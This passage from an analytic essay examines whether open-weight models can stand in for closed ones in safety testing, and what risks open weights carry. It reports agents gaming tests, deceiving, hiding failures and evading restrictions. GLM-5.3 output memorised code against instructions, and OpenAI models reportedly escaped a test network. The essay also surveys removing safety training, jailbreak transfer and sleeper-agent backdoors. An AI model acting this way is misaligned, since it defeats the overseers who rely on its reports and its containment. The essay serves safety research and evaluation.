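These figures describe the largest open models, which most university labs can't run. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. A researcher with one good consumer chip may therefore be studying the abilities that closed models had up to a year ago.

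### Abilities that appear only in the stronger model

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in risk, because abilities sometimes jump. In AISI's tests on expert-level hacking tasks, reported in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.4 passed 52.4% and GPT-5.5, released seven weeks later, passed 71.4%. AISI warned in July that its estimate of the gap between open and closed models couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat that spring's jumps.

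Kimi K3.1 Pro has since largely caught up. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot released Kimi's weights in November, so for about five months outsiders had no downloadable model on which to study hacking at that level.

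Long tasks exaggerate small differences between models. One of AISI's simulated attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. A model that completes each step 90% of the time and can't retry would finish the whole attack about 3% of the time (0.9³²). At 98% per step, it would finish about 52% of the time. AISI ran each model ten times, and the weaker model would have about a 70% chance of failing all ten runs. A tester might reasonably report that it can't complete the attack, and the next closed model could then complete it about half the time.

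### How closed models tend to behave

A model's behavior depends heavily on its post-training, which each developer does differently. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared how often 72 models violated safety requirements. The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 closed models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones. Using the open-weight median to estimate the closed one would have given a figure about three times the actual rate.

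Keeping the weights private doesn't in itself make a model safer, though. An old closed model, a version of GPT-3.5, had a violation rate of 93.3%, as high as the worst open models. The study also examined release date and model size. Differences in how much safety training each developer did probably explain much of the gap between open and closed models.

Researchers can use an open model to show that a tendency is possible, and they can study the model's weights to investigate where it comes from. They can't use it to estimate how common the tendency is in a closed model such as Claude, or to rule it out there. For example, testing Llama could not have revealed that GPT-4o became excessively flattering after a single update in April 2025.

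### Do jailbreaks carry over?

The case for using open models as stand-ins for closed ones relies heavily on a 2023 finding by Zou and colleagues that attacks developed on small open models also worked on several hosted chatbots. The attacks worked much less often on Claude 2 than on GPT-3.5. Developers have since replaced all of those models, so the study's success rates can't be used to estimate current ones.

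Some weaknesses in open-weight models can't carry over to closed ones. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that many prompt-based attacks apply to both, while attacks that alter the weights apply only to open models. For example, a researcher who trains her copy of Llama to stop refusing requests hasn't found a flaw that a ChatGPT user could exploit.

*JailBound* (2026) reports how often attack prompts that had worked on Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, also worked on other models. Among the Llama and Qwen models, the rate ranged from 24% for Llama 3.2 11B to 61% for Qwen3.5-9B. Anthropic's and OpenAI's closed models had the lowest rates in the study, and Google's Gemini models fell in between. A failure on one open model is therefore a reason to check closed models for it, but they often won't share it.

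It would help to know beforehand which open model resembles a given closed one. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied this with 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They gave every model the same 10,329 adversarial prompts and collected ten answers to each. They also measured how similar the models' internal representations were. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they listed the 100 other prompts that a model represented most similarly, and compared the lists from two models. Two lists that share 50 prompts contain 150 different prompts between them, so their similarity is 50/150, or one-third.

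Jailbreaks transferred more often when they worked strongly on the original model and when the two models were similar. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs also shared weaknesses. Measuring similarity this way requires both models' activations, so an outsider can't do it for Claude. Model family isn't a reliable substitute. In *JailBound*, prompts that jailbroke Qwen2.5-14B worked on 50% of attempts against the smallest Llama model but only 36% against the smallest Qwen2.5.

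The rates also depend on how the answers are graded. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran one attack on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B and had several automated graders judge the same answers. One grader rated 4.4% of Llama 2's answers and 1.9% of Llama 3's as harmful, which makes Llama 2 look weaker. Another gave 3.5% and 7.7%, which reverses the order. One of the researchers read all the answers and found little difference, 4.2% against 5.0%. If two papers use different graders, a gap of a few points between an open model and a closed one may not reflect a real difference between the models.

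### What a local copy leaves out

A local copy runs without the developer's filters and account monitoring, so a test of it usually overstates how much harmful material the public can get. A test can also understate risks if the copy lacks the hosted model's tools. For example, a copy without a browser won't encounter malicious instructions planted on a web page, as a hosted chatbot that searches the web might. Developers also give hosted models hidden instructions, which could make them more or less cautious. They may update a hosted model without notice, or limit it invisibly, as Anthropic briefly did with Fable 5.

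Results from an open model's weights can also fail to apply to the developer's hosted version of the same model. Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. The downloaded weights reflect that training but don't include the added systems, so a test of the weights doesn't measure the safety of Z.ai's own service.

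A simple sum shows how much the filters can matter. A researcher sends 1,000 phishing requests to a local copy, and it complies with 800. A hosted product runs the same model behind separate filters, which miss 5% of those failures. Users then get 40 emails, and the product fails on 4% of requests instead of 80%:

share that gets through = share the model fails on × share of those failures the filters miss = 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04

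The 5% has to be the share of the model's own failures that the filters miss. If the developer measured it on harmful requests in general, the calculation assumes that the model and the filters fail independently. The filters then miss 50 of the 1,000 requests, and the model complies with 80% of those, or 40. If the failures are correlated, so that the filters miss only requests the model also complies with, all 50 get through. That raises the answer from 4% to just 5%, because the model alone stops only 20% of the requests.

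Correlation between the two layers' failures matters far more when both layers are good. If the model fails on 5% of requests and the filters miss 5%, about 2.5 requests in 1,000 get through when the failures are independent. If both layers fail on the same requests, 50 in 1,000 get through, which is 20 times as many.

The tester's own prompts can make the estimate even less accurate. She rewords a request until the model complies, and if the new wording works by disguising the request's purpose, it may get past a filter too. If the filters miss 40% of her reworded requests, an 80% failure rate in the model becomes 32% in the product, eight times the original estimate.

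Real filters have blind spots of this kind. In the study by Wan and colleagues, the researcher who read the answers judged 48 harmful. Llama Guard 3, a downloadable filter from Meta, missed three of these, or about 6%. OpenAI's Moderation tool missed 35, or 73%, and 23 of the 35 were answers to requests for misinformation, a category the tool doesn't have. If a model failed on 80% of requests, harmful answers to 5% of requests would get past Llama Guard at these miss rates, and 58% would get past Moderation. The sample is small, and the study used both tools as graders rather than as part of a product. A researcher could still install Llama Guard next to her own model and measure how often both fail together, but she can test the filters that protect Claude or ChatGPT only through the product.

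### Which models do researchers study?

In 2024, researchers' red teaming concentrated on Llama 2 and OpenAI's models. One reason may be that, of the seven companies Longpre and colleagues compared, only Meta and, in part, OpenAI gave outsiders access to more than a model's final answers. Longpre and colleagues also report that researchers would rather test deployed systems with millions of users, where flaws do immediate harm.

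Access still seems to shape which models researchers test, though hardware may now matter as much as company policy. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers but recorded the papers' datasets and graders, not the models they attacked, so the review can't show whether the work has spread to a wider range of models. Their own experiments, published in 2026, used two Llama models from 2023 and 2024. Angell and colleagues studied no model with more than 70 billion parameters. The source model in *JailBound* has 14 billion parameters and fits on a single chip, while Kimi K3.1 Pro is 200 times as large. Three studies can't establish how common this is, but small, older models are clearly still used in new safety research.

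Researchers have good reasons to use old, small models such as Llama 2. Results are easier to compare when many teams have tested the same model, and a small model lets students run thousands of trials cheaply. But the results don't necessarily apply to AI in general. A defence that works on Llama 2 may be useless on a model that can plan a 32-step attack, and a weakness in Llama 2 may be one that developers fixed years ago in later models.

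### Questions that still need an account

Local testing can settle questions about a model's weights, such as whether the model has memorised a book or whether it still refuses harmful requests after compression. It can also show that an open-weight model has an ability, which is enough to justify a warning about stronger closed models. But researchers need the deployed product to measure how often ChatGPT recommends a dangerous dose of paracetamol this month, what Anthropic's classifiers miss, or how quickly a developer stops someone who keeps trying to misuse a model.

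Researchers can at least do less of their work on the closed model by starting with an open one. A researcher might design her test, choose a grader and fix her mistakes on the open model, then try a random sample of 60 of the prompts that worked there on the closed model. If none of the 60 works, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the prompts that worked on the open model would work on the closed one. Sending 60 requests is much less likely to get her account flagged than sending 10,000. But she would learn nothing about weaknesses that only the closed model has, because she chose only prompts that worked on the open one.

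Sending 60 forbidden requests breaks a usage policy, just as sending 10,000 does. Anthropic has opened a HackerOne programme through which security researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks they find in Fable 5, but a team that wants to confirm a finding about medical advice would still have to use an ordinary account.

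## What risks come with open weights and local testing?

People have downloaded GLM-5.3 from Hugging Face more than 440,000 times, so one more copy on the phishing researcher's computer adds almost nothing to the danger. Z.ai created most of that danger when it published the weights in August. People often judge such a release by its marginal risk, which is the harm it makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow, including other models, search engines and ordinary hacking software.

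The marginal risk of a single test depends on what the researcher does. If a researcher asks her local copy of a model for a phishing email, records that it complied and deletes the email, the risk is close to zero. The risk is higher if she trains the model on attack code and leaves the result on a shared server, or runs it as an agent on a machine with internet access.

### What a developer gives up

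Z.ai can't recall GLM-5.3 the way OpenAI recalled its faulty version of GPT-4o, because other people hold copies. Axios reported that the company acknowledged, when it announced the model, that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used the weights. If Z.ai finds a serious flaw, it can release a repaired version and ask people to switch, but someone who profits from the flaw has no reason to switch.

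The developer also loses control of the safeguards it trained into the model. Refusals depend on the same weights as everything else the model does, so anyone who can train the model further can weaken them. This is usually cheap, because the attacker doesn't have to teach the model anything new. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues reported removing the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 while keeping its general abilities. Researchers have since tried to build refusals that survive retraining. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined two such methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the attack could defeat them.

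When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 in July, the model seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. But CAISI warned that people who host such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however well it resists jailbreak prompts.

Finally, nobody monitors what people do with their copies. Anthropic could disrupt the operations in its September misuse report because the attackers were using Claude on Anthropic's servers. Z.ai has no record of GLM-5.3's misuse unless the attacker uses Z.ai's own service. Japan's AI Safety Institute has pointed to reports of attackers running an open-weight model on cloud servers they had hijacked, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Such cases are usually discovered only if somebody investigates the victim's systems, so the number of known cases is weak evidence of how common they are.

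### How dangerous is GLM-5.3?

Four organisations published tests of GLM-5.3's hacking ability within about six weeks. CAISI was first, on 17 September. Anthropic followed on 29 September, and the testing company Irregular and Japan's institute published theirs at the end of October.

| Evaluator | Test | GLM-5.3's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Building attacks on known flaws, best of three attempts | About 9.8 points out of 16 | Leading US systems about four months ahead overall |
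| Anthropic | Building working attacks | 12% of attempts | Mythos, 14% |
| Irregular | Multi-stage attacks on simulated networks | 3 of 13 completed | GPT-6 Astra, 9 of 10 in a different test |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Same benchmark as CAISI, normally one attempt | 8.34 points out of 16 | Claude Opus 4.8, 5.22; GLM-5.2, 3.37 |

Anthropic's study is the most alarming. Fasano and colleagues compare GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders in April because it could build complete attacks on its own. In their simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. They conclude that Z.ai's lax safeguards significantly increase malicious users' ability to hack.

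Anthropic sells models that compete with GLM-5.3 and has chosen to restrict its own most capable ones, so it has a commercial interest in showing that publishing weights is dangerous. In the comparison with Claude, "safeguarded" presumably means that Claude ran behind Anthropic's filters, whereas a downloaded GLM-5.3 has none. The comparison fairly represents what a criminal faces, but it doesn't show which company trained its model better to refuse. Even if GLM-5.3 had refused every harmful request, that would have offered limited protection, because attackers with the weights could retrain the model. Stronger refusals would mainly have helped on hosted services, where users can't retrain it.

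CAISI doesn't sell models, but it is part of a government that is competing with China over AI. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and put it around four months behind the leading US systems. For this evaluation CAISI used ExploitBench, on which it and the UK's AISI had also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Counting the best of three attempts gives a higher score than a single try, but attackers can also try more than once.

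Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 longer attack scenarios based on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route through a network and recover when something failed. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that it completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular had found that the previous version did best on short, self-contained tasks. With only 13 scenarios, the GLM-5.3 result is consistent with a true completion rate anywhere from about 5% to 54%. Irregular has also tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, so it isn't a complete outsider to the dispute over openness.

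CAISI and Irregular agree that GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models and trailed the best American ones. The gap looks much wider in Irregular's figures, probably because small weaknesses add up over a long attack. It looks narrowest in Anthropic's figures, but those cover only building an attack. Anthropic had to bypass safeguards, whereas GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks, possibly because the scenarios resembled authorised exercises. That would suggest that a plausible setting is enough to get the model to help.

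### A score of 0.61 that became 8.34

The Japanese test shows how easily an evaluator can get such a measurement wrong. Its 41 tasks were based on known flaws in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model had to submit its attack code to a grading tool, which ran it and awarded up to 16 points depending on how much control the code gained.

At first GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, well below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The institute found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. The test software had been dropping most of the model's earlier reasoning between steps. After the institute changed three settings, GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 and GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37. Because the institute changed all three settings at once, it can't tell which one mattered most.

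The new figure is close to the 8.70 that Z.ai reported, so an outside body has roughly confirmed a developer's claim by running the weights itself. GLM-5.3 reached the highest level of control in eight tasks, Opus 4.8 in one and GLM-5.2 in none. The whole run cost an estimated $679, or about $85 for each of the eight successes. Opus's score comes from the institute's earlier test, so Opus may have been run with worse settings.

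Even the corrected score doesn't show that GLM-5.3 can take over somebody's browser, because the institute ran V8 without the barriers that a real browser puts around it. The flaws were also public, and the model may have seen solutions during training. Irregular found a similar problem when it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code the model had memorised contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, so the results may overstate its ability to discover new flaws. Old flaws are still a concern, because a criminal can use a memorised attack against an unpatched server.

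GLM-5.2 is a more useful comparison than Mythos for judging GLM-5.3's marginal risk, because most attackers couldn't get Mythos but could already download GLM-5.2. On the hardest level, GLM-5.2 got none and GLM-5.3 got eight. By the same reasoning, GLM-5.3's marginal risk has fallen since November, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, an even stronger model. Some risk remains because Kimi needs nearly four times as much memory.

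### Estimating the worst case before release

Before publishing weights, a developer has to assume that somebody will remove the refusals and train the model to do harm. In 2025, OpenAI tried this on gpt-oss and described the experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al.). OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, it used tasks related to creating biological threats and gave the model a web browser. For hacking, it used contests in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems.

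The harmful versions still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" threshold for both risks. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have been slightly more capable in biology, but it wasn't a substantial advance. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

The method is clearly better than testing only the version of a model that refuses harmful requests. But it sets only a lower bound on the worst case, because OpenAI could report only the most harmful model its own staff managed to make. Other people may have better data, and training methods and agent software will improve while the weights stay the same. A developer that made a mistake like the one behind the Japanese institute's first score could also publish a dangerous model, believing it was weaker than the previous one.

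Comparing each release with existing open models can also hide cumulative risk. If ten successive releases each raise the expected harm by 5%, each increase looks minor, but together they raise it by 63%. A fixed threshold avoids this problem, and OpenAI's comparison with o3 partly served as one.

Z.ai relied more on a delay. It published GLM-5.3's scores on two hacking benchmarks but held back the weights for about two weeks while security partners it had vetted examined the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models. Baptista and Chen quote a more favourable view, that Chinese developers are becoming more sophisticated at managing the risks of open weights. Such a review can uncover a danger, but two weeks is hardly enough time to remove one that comes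 from the model's skill itself.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Removing a model's refusals can't expose knowledge the model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation required and didn't noticeably harm the models' other abilities.

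The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods could withstand. That is a strong result for an open-weight safeguard, but renting a chip for that much training on a model this small would cost less than $100. The experiment doesn't show whether the filtered models would resist a patient group with more text and a bigger budget. They could also still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt, as an agent with a search tool might.

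Newer work suggests that the protection could grow with model size. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest models needed about 7,000 times as much computing power to reach a given level of medical ability as they would have without the filter. Those models were tiny compared with GLM-5.3, and whether the trend continues at larger sizes is an open question.

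Filtering training data works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous pathogens and still have a useful assistant, but a model can't become good at repairing software without learning how software breaks. Z.ai couldn't remove that knowledge from GLM-5.3 without losing much of what its customers want.

### What a local tester owes other people

A researcher who runs GLM-5.3 as an agent has to keep it away from other people's computers, because telling it to stay inside the test isn't enough. Irregular explicitly told the model not to output code from memory, but it repeatedly did so to reach correct answers. AsiaOne reports that Reuters found at least 20 studies and evaluations documenting deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents powered by Chinese models, but no evidence that any agent had escaped its operators'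 control by itself.

The safest arrangement is a machine with no route to the internet and no real passwords on it. She can install the tools beforehand so that the agent never needs to download any. Even a connection that allows only software downloads is risky, because OpenAI's models escaped through one before they attacked Hugging Face. She should also try to reach the internet from the test machine before she starts, because the operators of some of the hosted tests that went wrong in 2026 wrongly believed the tests were offline. A university can require that somebody who is able to cut the power watch whenever she runs the agent.

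Modified copies of a model need more protection than the original. If somebody stole a version of GLM-5.3 that a researcher had trained to write phishing emails, the added risk would be small, since criminals can make their own. A version trained on unpublished attack code could be more useful to them than anything they can download. Training methods that need little computing power save their changes in a separate file that can be small enough to email by accident. The researcher should encrypt that file and limit who can open it. Others should check the results, preferably on her own machine, and she should then delete the file.

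The files a researcher downloads can also be dangerous. Some older formats for weights can run hidden code when a program opens them. In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. A newer format, safetensors, avoids this problem by storing only numbers, though a model's page may also include scripts that she ought to read before running. She can check whether anyone has swapped a file by comparing its digital fingerprint with the developer's.

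A matching fingerprint doesn't show that a model is harmless. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Someone who posts a compressed or retrained copy of a model could hide similar behaviour in it, so the developer's original is usually the better choice.

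The researcher also has to decide how much dangerous text to keep. To measure a refusal rate, she only needs to record whether the model complied. Attack code should stay in the isolated lab where she tested it, and nobody should test a pathogen recipe by following it. Criminal laws on what a model may generate still apply when she works at home.

Jailbreaks are harder to publish safely for open models than for closed ones. The usual 90-day wait before publication gives a closed model's developer time to block the jailbreak. GLM-5.3's developer cannot fix the copies that people already have, so the details could be just as useful to a criminal after the wait. The wait still gives hosting companies a chance to add filters. A researcher can publish the success rate, the grading method and the exact model version, and share the prompts privately with others who want to repeat the test. If the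 model finds a flaw in real software, the researcher should tell the software's maintainers first.

### Who gains more from open models?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to assess marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The analyst names a specific threat, works out how serious it is without open models and how well current defences handle it, and then looks for evidence of additional harm. When they applied this method to existing studies of misuse, they found too little evidence to establish the marginal risk. For phishing, for example, criminals could already write convincing emails, and a spam filter that checks the sender is effective no matter who wrote the text.

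The risk of hacking now makes openness harder to defend, but its supporters have good arguments. Z.ai wrote that a world with open attack surfaces "must also have an open shield", and it offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. It also argued that small security teams shouldn't have to depend on a few closed developers. Hugging Face's investigation of its own break-in showed that safeguards on hosted models can block defenders when they most need them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 matched leading US models at investigating attacks and finding flaws.

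Independent testers also benefit. The Japanese institute did not need Z.ai's consent to test GLM-5.3. The result it published corrected its 2 October finding that advanced attack skills had spread only to a limited extent among open models.

One argument is that attackers gain more than defenders from open weights. Many defenders can already apply for a closed model with fewer restrictions, whereas criminals have to deceive its developer and may lose the account. Open weights therefore give some criminals a new ability, while giving many defenders a cheaper version of something they could have had. Attackers also need only one unpatched machine, while defenders have to find the flaw, repair it and get every customer to install the repair. A better model speeds up only part of that work.

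This argument seems right for the first weeks after a release with a large jump in ability, when many systems are still exposed. It is weaker over the long run, because defenders can use the same model to check their own code before they publish it. The benefit to testers doesn't settle the question, because researchers could do much of their work on deception or bias with a model that isn't the best available at hacking.

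### US proposals to restrict open weights

The emphasis of US policy on open weights has changed several times. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised against restricting them for the time being and recommended collecting evidence on their marginal risk. An export rule from January 2025 covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American developers to release open models.

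Chinese models have since become the main concern. Senator Josh Hawley had already introduced a bill in January 2025 to ban imports of Chinese AI technology, which critics took to include downloading a model such as DeepSeek's. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release formidable systems with open weights, and calls them a serious and growing threat to US national security. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, Axios wrote that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. That is still short of a rule, and Trump's June order on reviews before release is voluntary for developers.

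An American ban could stop US companies from publishing weights and US hosts from offering Chinese ones. It couldn't delete copies in other countries, and criminals who break into hospital systems would probably ignore an import rule. Universities would obey it, so without an exemption for research, the ban could take GLM-5.3 away from the people testing it more reliably than from those misusing it. A ban on future American releases would make more sense if American open models were ahead, since it would then withhold something that attackers couldn't get elsewhere.

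### Would delay or shared custody be safer?

A delay helps if defenders can use the time. The organisations that got access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, and they had about four months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Such head starts are getting shorter. In July 2026, AISI put the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

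A developer could restore some of the lost time by offering its model only through an API for three months before publishing the weights. Independent testers would then work on older models than they do now, but most academic studies take longer than three months anyway. Defenders could use the delay to make repairs if the developer gave enough of them access. Two weeks, as with GLM-5.3, is only enough to fix a few urgent flaws. Even a long delay does little for biological risks, because no software update protects people from a pathogen. Filtering the training data is more promising there.

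The other option is to give the weights only to research institutions. Meta tried a version of this in February 2023, when it sent the first LLaMA model to researchers whose applications it had approved. The weights leaked online within about a week. An institution can reduce that risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting researchers run experiments there remotely. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US project led by Northeastern University, does this with large open models. Researchers can read and change a model's activations without downloading the weights.

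That arrangement would still allow many of the tests that need access to the weights of a model too dangerous to publish, and university labs wouldn't have to pay for the hardware. Researchers would again need accounts, which the institution could close. But the institution wouldn't be selling the model, so it would have less reason to object to embarrassing results. Developers would still have to agree to hand over the weights, and they might insist on a right to approve users or publications, which would bring back the restrictions that drove many testers to open models.
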